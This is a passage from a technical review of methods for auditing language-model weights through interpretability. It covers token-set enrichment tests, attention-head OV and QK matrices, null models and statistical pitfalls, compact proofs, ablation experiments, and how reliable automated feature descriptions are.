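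- Spelling rules gave tokens that start with a space (33,135), start with a capital letter (16,777), are all capitals (2,775), are all digits (1,691) or are punctuation (529).
- Software that labels parts of speech gave sets of verb forms, including 413 base forms such as "take" and 216 past-tense forms.
- Lists of popular American first names gave 300 boys' names and 300 girls' names.

Testing the set of all-capital tokens showed that one feature's top tokens were misleading. They suggested that the feature promotes pairs of capital letters after a space, but it scored highly for the whole set, and a chart of its scores showed that it raises many other all-capital tokens. The feature also improved GPT-2's predictions before longer words in capitals, which supports the broader reading.

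The feature with the highest score promotes verbs ending in "-ing". The set also contained " Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the software had mislabelled as verbs, and the feature did not promote them. Because of these errors in the set, a reviewer who saw only the score would conclude that the feature was less consistent than it is.

Another feature scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles. Most English verbs use one form for both, as in "walked", so the two sets share many tokens, and a high score for one almost guarantees a high score for the other. Only verbs with two different forms, such as "began" and "begun", could show whether the feature responds to one set or both, and the researchers did not test them.

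The names produced the most misleading result. One feature scored much higher for boys' names than for girls' names, but the tokens it promoted most included titles such as "Mr" rather than the common boys' names. The tokens it suppressed most were related to women, and it often became active on punctuation after "he" or "his". The feature seems to concern male subjects in general, and boys' names were the closest set on the list. A feature that scored highly for girls' names fitted its label better, since it also promoted girls' names outside the top 300, such as " Nicole" and " Louise".

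The researchers did not calculate p-values. They plotted the scores, labelled the top three features for each set and inspected some of them. That is reasonable for exploratory work, and they said that anyone using the method at scale should estimate the false discovery rate. But some sets scored higher than others across most features, so the same score can be impressive for one set and ordinary for another. Without a null model, a reviewer cannot tell from the plots which scores to believe. Because the researchers had selected features with long positive tails, the results also reveal little about features that mainly suppress tokens.

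Most later work on language models does not use named sets. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses the same projection but prints each feature's top ten tokens for people to read. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) classifies a feature as meaningful partly by how similar the embeddings of its top ten tokens are. This requires no named sets, but the top tokens of a direction tend to be similar anyway. Miyashita's cluster score has the same weakness.

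Full enrichment tests are easier to find in work on models of biological cells. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) tests features against 56 cell types and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. *Rethinking One Gene, One Token* (2026) describes a model whose vocabulary includes 79,536 sets of genes, and tests whether each set matches a known pathway. The paper specifies the background list, the test, both corrections and the databases, so readers can question its choices. For example, the background contains 47,495 genes, but only 19,408 of them occur in any set, and a narrower background might make some matches look weaker.

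### Testing known relations between tokens

An OV matrix links pairs of tokens, so a reviewer can test a set of pairs instead of a set of single tokens. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, did this for 20 relations, such as country to capital, verb to past tense and English to Spanish. They collected between about 30 and 450 pairs for each relation and scored every head in six models:

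score = (pairs in which the second token is among the k highest entries in the first token's row) / (all pairs)

For most relations, k was 10, or 25 for Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. A head counted as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. To find heads that suppress the second token, they reversed the signs. In all but the largest model, they passed the embeddings through the first feed-forward block before calculating the rows, so their matrices differ slightly from those the plain OV formula gives.

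In Pythia 12B, the best head for capitals scored 97%, which is 31 of the 32 pairs.

Elhelo and Geva also compared real heads with random ones, which they made by replacing each head's combined value and output weights with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. They kept the trained embeddings. In GPT-2 xl, a larger version of GPT-2 with 1,200 heads, 250 real heads and five random ones implemented at least one relation. In the other five models, no random head did. Keeping the trained embeddings makes this a fairer null model than pure noise, but the random weights lack a real head's low rank, so the comparison may underestimate how often chance produces a match.

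A head can pass this test without having learned the relation, and a comparison with random weights would not reveal the problem. GPT-2's list has 43 countries, so a head that promoted the same seven capitals after every country would match 7 of the 43 pairs, or 16%, and would pass without linking any country to its own capital. The problem is worse for nouns and pronouns, which are listed in pairs such as "Anna" and "she". A head that promoted every pronoun after every token could score close to 100%. Reviewers can check for this by shuffling the pairs, so that France is paired with Tokyo, for example. The score should fall sharply if the head has learned the relation, but would not change if the head always promotes the same capitals.

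Elhelo and Geva's other checks make it unlikely that most of their findings are of this kind. Their method recovered all five of the main heads that earlier researchers had found to copy or suppress names in the smallest GPT-2. They also switched off the 45 heads in Pythia 6.9B with the highest scores for capitals. Accuracy on questions about capitals fell from 97% to zero, while accuracy on an unrelated task did not change. When they switched off random heads instead, accuracy on capitals stayed at 96%. The damage was not always so specific. In GPT-2 xl, switching off 54 heads that link a year to the next one also cut accuracy on a control task from 71% to 45%.

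### Describing operations that nobody listed

Because a list of 20 relations would miss most of what heads do, Elhelo and Geva searched 2,224 heads in two models for patterns without using a list. For each head, they measured how much it lengthens or shrinks each token's embedding, took the 30 tokens with the highest ratios of new length to old, and found the five outputs that the head promotes most for each. They gave these lists to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to describe any pattern or report that there was none.

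GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads. One head in Pythia 6.9B links periods of time to longer ones: weeks to months, months to years and years to decades. A head in GPT-2 xl links science fiction terms, such as "Jedi" and "lightsaber".

Five graduate students then judged the results for 272 heads. In 80% of cases, they agreed with GPT-4o on whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students could not see. When the students saw a pattern, GPT-4o had described one 95% of the time, and they rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions as poor.

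The errors were one-sided, which the overall figure of 80% does not show. The percentages imply that the students saw no pattern in about 130 heads, and that GPT-4o described a pattern in over a third of them. About a quarter of its descriptions would then be of patterns that the students could not see. The students judged with GPT-4o's description in front of them, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

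The lists contain 150 cells from a matrix of more than 2.5 billion, and how those cells are chosen matters a great deal. Elhelo and Geva compared their selection with the largest entries in each GPT-2 xl matrix. On average, the two selections shared about 1% of their combined contents, so a reviewer who sorted by size would have read almost entirely different evidence about the same head.

### The wrong background

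Biologists have used enrichment tests for over 20 years, and they often misuse them. *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues, 2022) examined 235 analyses in 186 articles from 2019. Of the over-representation analyses, 95% used an unsuitable background list or did not describe one. In 43% of analyses, the researchers did not report correcting for multiple tests. Only 15% had no major problem. In a larger sample, neither journal rank nor citation count predicted better methods.

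The survey covered only open-access articles and could not show how many of their conclusions were wrong. Some researchers may also have used the right method without describing it. To see how much the mistakes matter, Wijesooriya and colleagues reanalysed seven datasets with both the right and the wrong background. On average, only 44% of the pathways found with either background were found with both. In a separate example, Bora and colleagues found 207 pathways with the right background, and the wrong one added 601 false ones.

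The background should contain only items that could have been on the list. An experiment on liver cells can't identify a gene that those cells don't use, so that gene doesn't belong in the background. A vocabulary may likewise contain reserved entries and tokens that hardly occurred in training. Suppose that 10,000 of GPT-2's tokens could never reach a feature's top 100, and none of them are digits. Removing them raises the expected number of digit tokens from 3.4 to 4.2 and the p-value for finding 12 from 1.4 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

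Software can also make the background too small. Ziemann and colleagues found that some programs discard every gene that belongs to no category. Suppose a reviewer's sets cover only 20,000 of GPT-2's tokens, including 80 of the feature's top 100. A program with this fault would calculate an expected count of 6.8 digit tokens among those 80. Finding 12 would then give a p-value of about 0.04, and the reviewer would probably miss the effect.

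Other programs leave out categories that share no member with the list, as if they had not tested them. This makes the correction for multiple tests too lenient, especially for short lists and small categories, which a review of top-30 token lists would have. In extreme cases, fixing this changed about half of the significant results. Only 4 of the 15 popular programs that Ziemann and colleagues examined handled both issues properly, so a reviewer should report which program they used, its version and its settings.

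### Related tokens are not independent evidence

The hypergeometric test treats each token as a separate draw, but related tokens tend to rise and fall together. If a direction promotes "NASA", it will probably promote "FBI" a little as well, because their unembedding vectors are similar. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives a formula for the effect on the average score of a set:

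variance inflation = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the size of the set and ρ is the average correlation between its members. For a random direction, the correlation between two tokens' scores is the cosine similarity of their unembedding vectors after the average token vector is subtracted from each.

Even a tiny correlation matters in a large set. With 2,775 all-capital tokens and an average correlation of 0.01, the variance is about 29 times what it would be if the tokens were independent. The rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in the earlier example would be 5 standard errors under independence, but is actually about 1. Nearly a quarter of random directions would appear to promote all-capital tokens with a p-value below 1 in 10,000, and as many would appear to suppress them. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction doesn't fix this, because it assumes the individual p-values are right. The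 effect might also explain why some token sets scored higher than others across most GPT-2 features.

Bleazard, Lamb and Griffiths-Jones (2015), in *Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis*, found the same problem in published research. MicroRNAs are small molecules that can each reduce the activity of hundreds of genes. Researchers often list the microRNAs that change in a disease, predict which genes they affect and test those genes for enrichment. Bleazard and colleagues ran this analysis on random microRNAs. Under the usual test's assumptions, a group of 39 should affect about 209 genes that help move ions across membranes. The random groups affected 250 on average, which gives a p-value of 6 in 10 million.

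To solve this, they compared each group of microRNAs with a million random groups of the same size, instead of with random sets of genes. They applied this method to 29 published lists from human and mouse studies. Every study had reported several enriched functions, but with this method only 5 of the 29 lists had any. The method could still detect a real effect. When they chose microRNAs that affect a particular function, it found that function.

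For a feature, the equivalent is to project many random directions onto the vocabulary, score the same token set on each, and count how often their scores match the feature's. For an attention head, a reviewer can randomise the value and output weights separately, which produces the null model that biclustering also needs.

A formula can also correct for the correlations, but the corrected test can miss true gene sets. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* reports a trial on seven datasets in which the standard test had found both a true and a false gene set. A test that adjusts for correlation removed the false set in all seven, but it also missed the true set in two.

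### Large sets and overlapping sets

A small effect can have a very small p-value when the groups are large. GPT-2 has 33,135 tokens that start with a space and 17,122 that do not. If a feature's average score differed between these groups by a twentieth of a standard deviation, the p-value would be below 1 in 10 million if the tokens were independent, but the difference would hardly affect the model's output. Sorting by p-value also favours large, general categories over small, specific ones. Bora and colleagues advise analysts to discard the results that fail the corrected threshold and sort the rest by effect size.

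They also recommend testing raised and lowered genes separately, because combining them led to 82% fewer significant results in one of their datasets. Ranking tokens by absolute score would similarly mix promoted and suppressed tokens.

When categories share members, one effect can look like several. A feature that promotes tokens without a leading space can appear to promote any category whose members mostly lack one, such as word endings. De Oliveira, dos Santos and Feltes (2026), in *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis*, suggest grouping related results or removing redundant ones, but warn that automatic methods often remove the smaller, more informative categories. A reviewer can also repeat the test on only the tokens that two overlapping sets do not share. If only one set is still enriched, that set explains the result better.

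### The sets that nobody listed

An enrichment test can detect only the sets that someone thought to include. In *Rethinking One Gene, One Token*, 87% of the gene sets match no Reactome pathway. The test can't show whether the genes in such a set have no common function or have one that Reactome doesn't contain. A feature that matches none of a reviewer's token sets is just as ambiguous. Elhelo and Geva's method also requires both halves of each pair to be single tokens, so it can't represent an idiom, or a country whose name the model splits into pieces.

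Researchers could generate the sets automatically, for example by having a language model propose them. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) introduces a method that learns shared features from the rows of the unembedding matrix. The tokens that share a feature could serve as a set, though someone would still have to decide what each set means. Those tokens have similar vectors, so the correlations within each set would be especially high, and an ordinary test would find the sets enriched in many random directions.

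An enrichment test can find a single harmful row, which biclustering does poorly, if the reviewer knows what to look for. Suppose a reviewer lists ten dangerous outputs and searches for them in the top 100 entries of each of the 7.2 million rows of GPT-2's OV matrices. If the ten tokens are roughly independent, a random top 100 would contain four or more of them about 3 times in a billion, so a row with four would be significant even after Bonferroni correction. But the search would miss a row that promotes ten dangerous outputs the reviewer hadn't listed.

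## Does the matrix, or its summary, describe what the model does?

A search may find a row that promotes dangerous outputs, but the model might never produce them. The matrix can misdescribe the model because its formula leaves out much of the model's computation, and a summary can misdescribe the matrix. Reviewers need to check for both problems, since fixing one doesn't fix the other.

### What the formulas leave out

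The OV formula treats a head as if it read only token embeddings. A head in a later layer reads the whole residual stream x, which also contains a vector p for the token's position and everything that earlier layers added:

x = W_E t + p + r₁ + r₂ + …

Here t picks out the token, and each r is the output of one earlier head or feed-forward block. If the head attends fully to this position, it adds the following to the logits:

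W_U W_OV x = W_U W_OV W_E t + W_U W_OV (p + r₁ + r₂ + …)

The OV matrix covers only the first term. For a head in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, the brackets contain 144 other vectors: the position, the outputs of 132 heads and those of 11 feed-forward blocks. The QK matrix leaves out even more, because the destination and the attended token each contribute a sum of 145 vectors. Multiplying the two sums gives 21,025 products, and the QK matrix contains only the product of the two token embeddings.

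Normalisation changes the scale. Before each block, and again before the unembedding, GPT-2 replaces x with

LN(x) = g × (x − mean) / σ + b

where σ is the standard deviation of the 768 numbers in x, and g and b are learned. An OV entry of 4 might therefore raise a logit by 4 in one text and by 0.5 in another, where σ is eight times as large. The order of the outputs within a row stays the same, provided the reviewer first multiplies g into the unembedding. Dar and colleagues ignored normalisation on the grounds that it changes an update's size but not its direction, which is true only after that step. Scale also affects attention. In the made-up head for countries and capitals, halving the QK scores cuts the attention on "France" from 95% to 82%.

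Later layers can alter what a head writes. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, give a formula for the full effect of adding a small vector v to the residual stream:

change in logits ≈ W_U (I + Jₙ) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁) v

Each J describes how one later block's output changes when its input changes slightly, and I stands for the copy of v that stays in the stream. With two later blocks, the product expands to I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁. Applied to v, these terms give v itself, each block's response to v, and the second block's response to the first block's response. Vocabulary projection keeps only the I term. In GPT-2, 23 blocks follow a head in the first layer, so the product has about 8.4 million terms.

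Finally, the model may never use a large entry. A head's direct effect on a logit is the OV entry multiplied by the attention the token receives, so an entry of 4 adds only 0.004 if the token gets 0.1% of the attention. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same problem in transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block with features that are mostly inactive. In a transcoder, one feature's effect on a later one is a fixed weight multiplied by the first feature's activation, which is often zero. The paper's method, WeightLens, uses the weights only to find tokens that might activate a feature, then runs the model on each token and discards those that don't activate it.

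### How well do token lists match behaviour?

Dar and colleagues found some support for reading weights through the vocabulary. They ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews and picked the most active weight vectors in each layer. The top 100 tokens for these vectors overlapped more with the top 100 for the layer's actual output than with those for a randomly chosen output.

They also trained a smaller GPT-2 to tell positive reviews from negative ones and projected the changes in its weights onto the vocabulary. Many of the changes corresponded to words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This worked for the query, key, value and feed-forward input weights but failed for the two sets of weights that write to the residual stream, which is surprising because vocabulary projection should suit those best. Their printed examples are selective, because they chose the heads by hand from 384 and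 drew the feed-forward examples from the roughly 5% of neurons whose input and output lists overlapped by at least 15%.

Lee and colleagues measured the match directly, using features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. Each feature has one vector that determines what activates it and another that it writes to the residual stream.

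To test the outputs, they forced each feature on after 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and found the 25 tokens that rose the most places in the model's ranking. They then counted how many of these were among each method's 25 predictions. To test the inputs, they collected at least 20 sentences that activate the feature, took the token in each sentence that activated it most, and checked those tokens against a second list of 25 predictions.

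| Model | Inputs, direct projection | Inputs, Query Lens | Outputs, direct projection | Outputs, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.7% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

For GPT-2, direct projection predicted about three of the 25 output tokens. A random list would contain 0.05% of them, so the projection carries information, but a reviewer who trusted the whole list would be wrong about most of it. The test is somewhat harsh, because a token that moves from tenth place to first counts as climbing only nine places. Including the indirect effects improved predictions a great deal for inputs but only a little for outputs. Both methods did worse for features further from whichever end of the model, input or output, was being tested.

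Some features whose direct lists consisted of word fragments had recognisable themes under Query Lens. When Lee and colleagues asked a language model to rate the coherence of GPT-2's output lists from 0 to 10, the average rose from 4.9 to 6.0 with Query Lens. But each J depends on the text, so Query Lens has to run the model on a reference input. It therefore loses the main attraction of these tables, which was that the lists came from the weights alone.

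Other features may have no meaningful list. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* counts a feature as coherent if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. On average, only 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed. These figures depend on thresholds the researchers set at the median of one layer, but the differences between layers remained when they changed the thresholds. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers had coherent output lists, compared with over half in the last layer.

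A feature can also affect the model by changing what its attention heads focus on. The researchers used the weights to find features that should make a head focus on a few targets, then removed those features while the model processed a text. The head's attention typically changed at least 43 times as much as when they removed a comparable feature. They ran each test on the passage that activates the feature most, so the effects on ordinary text are probably smaller. Even so, a reviewer who dismisses a feature because its token list looks like noise could be overlooking its effect on attention.

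### What a summary leaves out

To measure what a summary misses, a reviewer can rebuild the matrix from it and subtract the result from the original. If M is the original, with its rows centred, and M′ is the rebuilt version, the usual measure is the share of the squared entries left unexplained:

unexplained share = ‖M − M′‖² / ‖M‖²

For a singular value decomposition, M′ is the sum of the pieces the reviewer kept. For a list of blocks, M′ has each block's average in that block's cells and zero everywhere else.

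In the made-up head, keeping only the first singular piece leaves 17% unexplained (without centring, to keep the numbers simple). Leaving out the rest also creates a false effect. According to the first piece, attending to "Paris" lowers the logit of "Tokyo" by 1, but the true entry is 0.

A summary can also miss something serious while leaving only a tiny share of the matrix unexplained. Suppose the entries of a GPT-2 matrix have a standard deviation of 1, and one row raises ten dangerous outputs by 10 each. An increase of 10 multiplies the odds of an output by about 22,000. Yet those ten entries account for only 0.00004% of the matrix's sum of squares, so a summary could explain 99.99% of that sum and leave out all ten.

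A review should therefore also report the largest error in any cell and the row with the largest total error. Calculating the unexplained share takes little computation because the matrix has low rank, but finding the largest cell error requires computing every cell. That takes about 160 billion multiplications per head, which can still be done in seconds.

### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

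A small error in the numbers can still cause a large error in behaviour. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this by running simplified versions of a model alongside the original. They trained small two-layer models to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

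- They kept only the leading singular vectors of the head's queries and keys.
- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token.

With only four singular vectors, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Clustering had the same weakness. Giving all the attention to one token worked well even on new arrangements, but not on brackets nested more than ten deep. On those, the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original, so someone studying it would have overestimated the original's accuracy.

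Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention head at a time. In the worst case, which involved repeated words, they reduced a head from 64 dimensions to 16. Counting only cases that the original model got right, the simplified model gave the same prediction in 75% of the Java cases and as few as 61% in other languages. That head seems to copy words from earlier in the text. They found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java code.

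These models were small, and Friedman and colleagues calculated the singular vectors and clusters from samples of the training data. Decomposing a token-pair matrix requires no sample texts, so it avoids one possible cause of the failures. Friedman and colleagues also suggest another cause, that a numerically weak pattern can be essential for unusual inputs. The decomposition doesn't avoid this one, because a summary that keeps the largest patterns would drop the weak ones first.

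### Proving what a summary implies

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard. It argues that a good explanation of a model should let people prove how accurate the model is with less work than trying every input. The proof has to use the worst possible value for anything the explanation doesn't cover, so a vague explanation gives a weak guarantee.

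"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 tiny models trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head, no feed-forward block and a vocabulary of 64 tokens. The paper's explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

One proof relied on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If a model is right on every relevant sequence with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. Other proofs used more of the explanation and needed less computation, but guaranteed less:

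| What the proof does | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Tries all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Checks sequences with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treats some parts of the model separately | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also replaces the QK matrix with a low-rank summary | 67.5% | 4 million |
| Does the same, but bounds the summary's error more crudely | 28.4% | 4 million |

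The models' accuracy is the same in every row. A guarantee of 67.5% means that the proof failed to cover the remaining inputs, not that the models got them wrong.

The QK matrix's largest singular value was around 7,800 and the next was 13, so a low-rank summary with a single piece explained more than 99.99% of the squared entries. But the QK matrix is a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues summarised each one separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the guarantee became useless. If four matrices each have an error of 10%, for instance, the error in their product could reach 46% of the product of their sizes. In practice, the errors mostly didn't reinforce one another, but the researchers couldn't prove this without multiplying out the matrices. They see this as the main obstacle to proofs for larger models. They also found no short proof for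 the OV matrix and had to compute all of it.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate such proofs. It uses a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one set of features. The error grows from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 in every layer, an error in the first of 12 layers could grow 2,048-fold by the last. The researchers learned nothing from the resulting guarantee about their full model, which had 33 million parameters, but the bounds for a single feed-forward layer were informative.

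Other recent work proves narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for a small part of a network that provably agrees with the whole over a range of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both this approach and compact proofs still work only on small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a small circuit makes the same decisions as a simple program, and states that it does not aim to verify arbitrary language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies facts about attention for inputs close to a given one.

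Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closest to covering an ordinary language model. They bound the error of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders and transcoders one layer at a time, when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Both the bounds and the largest errors they could produce grow in later layers, so weaker proofs can't be the only reason the bounds grow. Their method can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

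### Testing a claim by changing the weights

A reviewer who can't prove a claim about a block can still test it by experiment:

1. Write down which inputs the block should affect, which outputs should change and in which direction.
2. Change the weights to remove the block, and compare the model's outputs before and after.
3. Repeat the measurement on unrelated text, where little should change.
4. Make several random changes of the same size and compare their effects.

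The model stores a head's value and output weights rather than the cells of its OV matrix, so the reviewer has to edit those weights. In a GPT-2 head, inserting a suitable 64 × 64 matrix between them removes one singular component. Removing a block of cells is less exact, because the edited matrix must still have low rank, so other cells will change too.

In the made-up head, "France" raises "Paris" by 4 and lowers "Tokyo" by 2. With the first piece removed, it raises both by 1. If the head matters as claimed, removing that piece should reduce the model's preference for "Paris" over "Tokyo" after "France" by up to 6 logits. The claim is in doubt if the preference doesn't change, and the experiment doesn't support it if random edits reduce the preference as much.

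In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) applied this kind of test to groups of whole heads rather than blocks of weights. Xu grouped heads that tend to focus sharply on the same texts, switched off one group at a time, and compared the damage with that from switching off five random groups of the same size. The groups passed in two ordinary models with about a billion parameters each.

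OLMoE is a model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. One grouping in this model matched known types of head about three standard deviations better than random divisions of the data did. But switching the group off improved the model's predictions. A reviewer who relied on the statistics alone would have reported a mechanism that the model didn't depend on.

Some of the successes are also weaker than they look. In one, switching off five heads raised the loss by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random groups. But the model got only 1% of those examples right with the heads on, so it had little ability to lose. The comparison also used only five random groups, so a sixth random group would have a one in six chance of raising the loss more than all of them.

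A correct claim about what a head does can fail a removal test because of redundancy. If two heads both link countries to capitals, removing one may hardly affect the answers. Later layers may also compensate for the missing output. In Pythia 1B, switching off a group lowered the correct token's logit by over 50 times the spread among the random groups, but raised the loss by only about twice the corresponding spread. Xu attributes the difference to other parts of the model partly replacing the missing output.

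Loss can also hide an effect when the model is very confident. Suppose "Paris" leads its only serious competitor by 10 logits, and removing a block cuts the lead to 6. The probability of "Paris" falls only from 99.995% to 99.75%. Measuring the difference in logits would reveal the change.

When the logit doesn't change either, the reviewer can remove suspected backups at the same time, but there may be many combinations to try. GPT-2's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. A clear, specific effect is therefore good evidence for a claim, while the lack of one is much weaker evidence against it.

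## Can a language model do the reading instead?

Someone has to read enough of a matrix to make a claim about it before reviewers can test that claim. One person would need about a million hours to read all of GPT-2's OV matrices. A language model can read a list in seconds and write a short description of it.

In 2024, EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models and tools, estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost $1,300. At the same price per item, doing the same for the 7.2 million rows of GPT-2's OV matrices would cost about $6,300, and for those of the largest Gemma 4 model about $436,000. It is harder to tell whether the descriptions are right.

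### How the usual method works

For a feature, the method has four steps:

1. Collect passages that activate the feature, and mark the tokens where it is most active. Some researchers also list the tokens that the feature promotes most.
2. Ask a language model for a short description of what the passages have in common.
3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, only some of which activate the feature, and ask it to pick those out.
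4. Score the description by how accurate the answers are.

EleutherAI tested each description on 50 passages that activated the feature and 20 that did not. It found that when step 1 used only the strongest examples, the descriptions were too narrow and did worse on passages that activated the feature weakly.

Researchers still work this way. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a small Gemini model reads 10 documents for each feature and describes the feature in at most 20 words. It then uses the description to predict how active the feature is in 50 documents.

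A reviewer could hold back tokens from a row of an OV matrix, since a row has no passages to hold back. One model would describe every second token in the row's top 60, and another would use that description to pick out the remaining 30 when they are mixed with other tokens. If the added tokens were random, the description "place names" would score as well as "French cities" for a row of French cities, so they should include close alternatives, such as German cities.

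### What a good score can hide

EleutherAI illustrates this problem with a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it would pass a test if the passages that don't activate the feature rarely contain "stop". The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't". As a stricter test, EleutherAI asked a model to write new sentences that fit each description. For a significant fraction of descriptions, the sentences didn't activate the corresponding feature.

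The usual score also tests only what activates a feature. One feature in EleutherAI's examples activated on function words and punctuation with no clear pattern, but the tokens it promoted most were "her", "she" and similar words. A model given this list described the feature correctly. The score can't confirm that description, which is about the tokens the feature promotes.

A more serious problem is that descriptions of an untrained model can also score well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions. In the larger models, the scores for the trained and random versions were similar. Scores fell to near chance only when each token received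 a new random vector every time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues found a likely reason. In a random network, a token still enters as the same vector each time, so a feature can respond to that one token. The description "active on the word 'the'" can then be correct even though the network has learned nothing. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the score does not measure that range. The score separated trained from random networks better in smaller models. A high score is therefore evidence that the description fits the feature, but a reviewer needs other evidence that the feature came from training.

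### Describing single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) applied a stricter test to individual weights, the smallest parts of a model. They studied two weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with about 98 or 99% of their weights forced to zero. Such models are easier to understand but less capable, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The study also included two ordinary, or dense, models for comparison.

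They set each weight to zero in turn and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. They showed Gemini 3 Flash those places, with eight tokens of context on either side, and asked it for a short Python rule that would pick them out. They collected about 100 candidate rules per weight and kept the best.

To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere, then put it back only where the rule applied. Suppose that removing a weight raises the model's loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of only 1, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. They then restored the weight only where the rule did not apply. If this recovers 20%, the score is

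min(0.9, 1 − 0.2) = 0.8

A weight counted as interpretable if its rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. A rule that picks up to half of the text at random should score at most about 0.5. One weight's rule, that the token is "import" or "from", scored almost perfectly. Both words are common in Python code.

The share of weights that passed depends heavily on the text used for the test. The strict test in the last column used ten new samples of text, and required the average score to be reliably high:

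| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract reports that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description that identifies their use. That range falls between the results of the two tests on new text. The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35%, the results for one new sample. The strict test removes rules that passed by luck, so its 10 to 15% is the safer figure for an audit.

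These percentages leave out the weights that are exactly zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call those weights trivially interpretable, and conclude that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have explanations. This is true but doesn't help a reviewer much, because everything the model does depends on the 1 or 2% of weights that aren't zero.

Under the strict test, at least 85% of the nonzero weights have no valid short description. Some may have a simple role that the rules couldn't express, since a rule can check nearby tokens but not, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight helps the model avoid closing a quotation too early. Its best rule scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use the eight tokens before it. Other weights may have several roles or an effect too small to measure. Even among the weights that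 affected predictions most, only about a quarter passed. Switching the model that writes the rules changed the share that passed by up to 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always did better.

The rules also describe when a weight matters, but not what it does then. The study sampled only feed-forward weights, so the percentages don't cover the attention weights that produce OV and QK matrices. Reviewers are also unlikely to see many sparse models. In a post on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the OpenAI team that developed the method calls these models extremely expensive to train and run, and doubts that anyone will use the method to train the most advanced models directly. In ordinary models, more than 98% of the sampled weights had no description that passed the strict test.

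Still, this is one of the better examples of using a language model in an audit, because anyone can rerun the Python rules and the result includes the share of weights that remain unexplained.

### Naming real and random lists of genes

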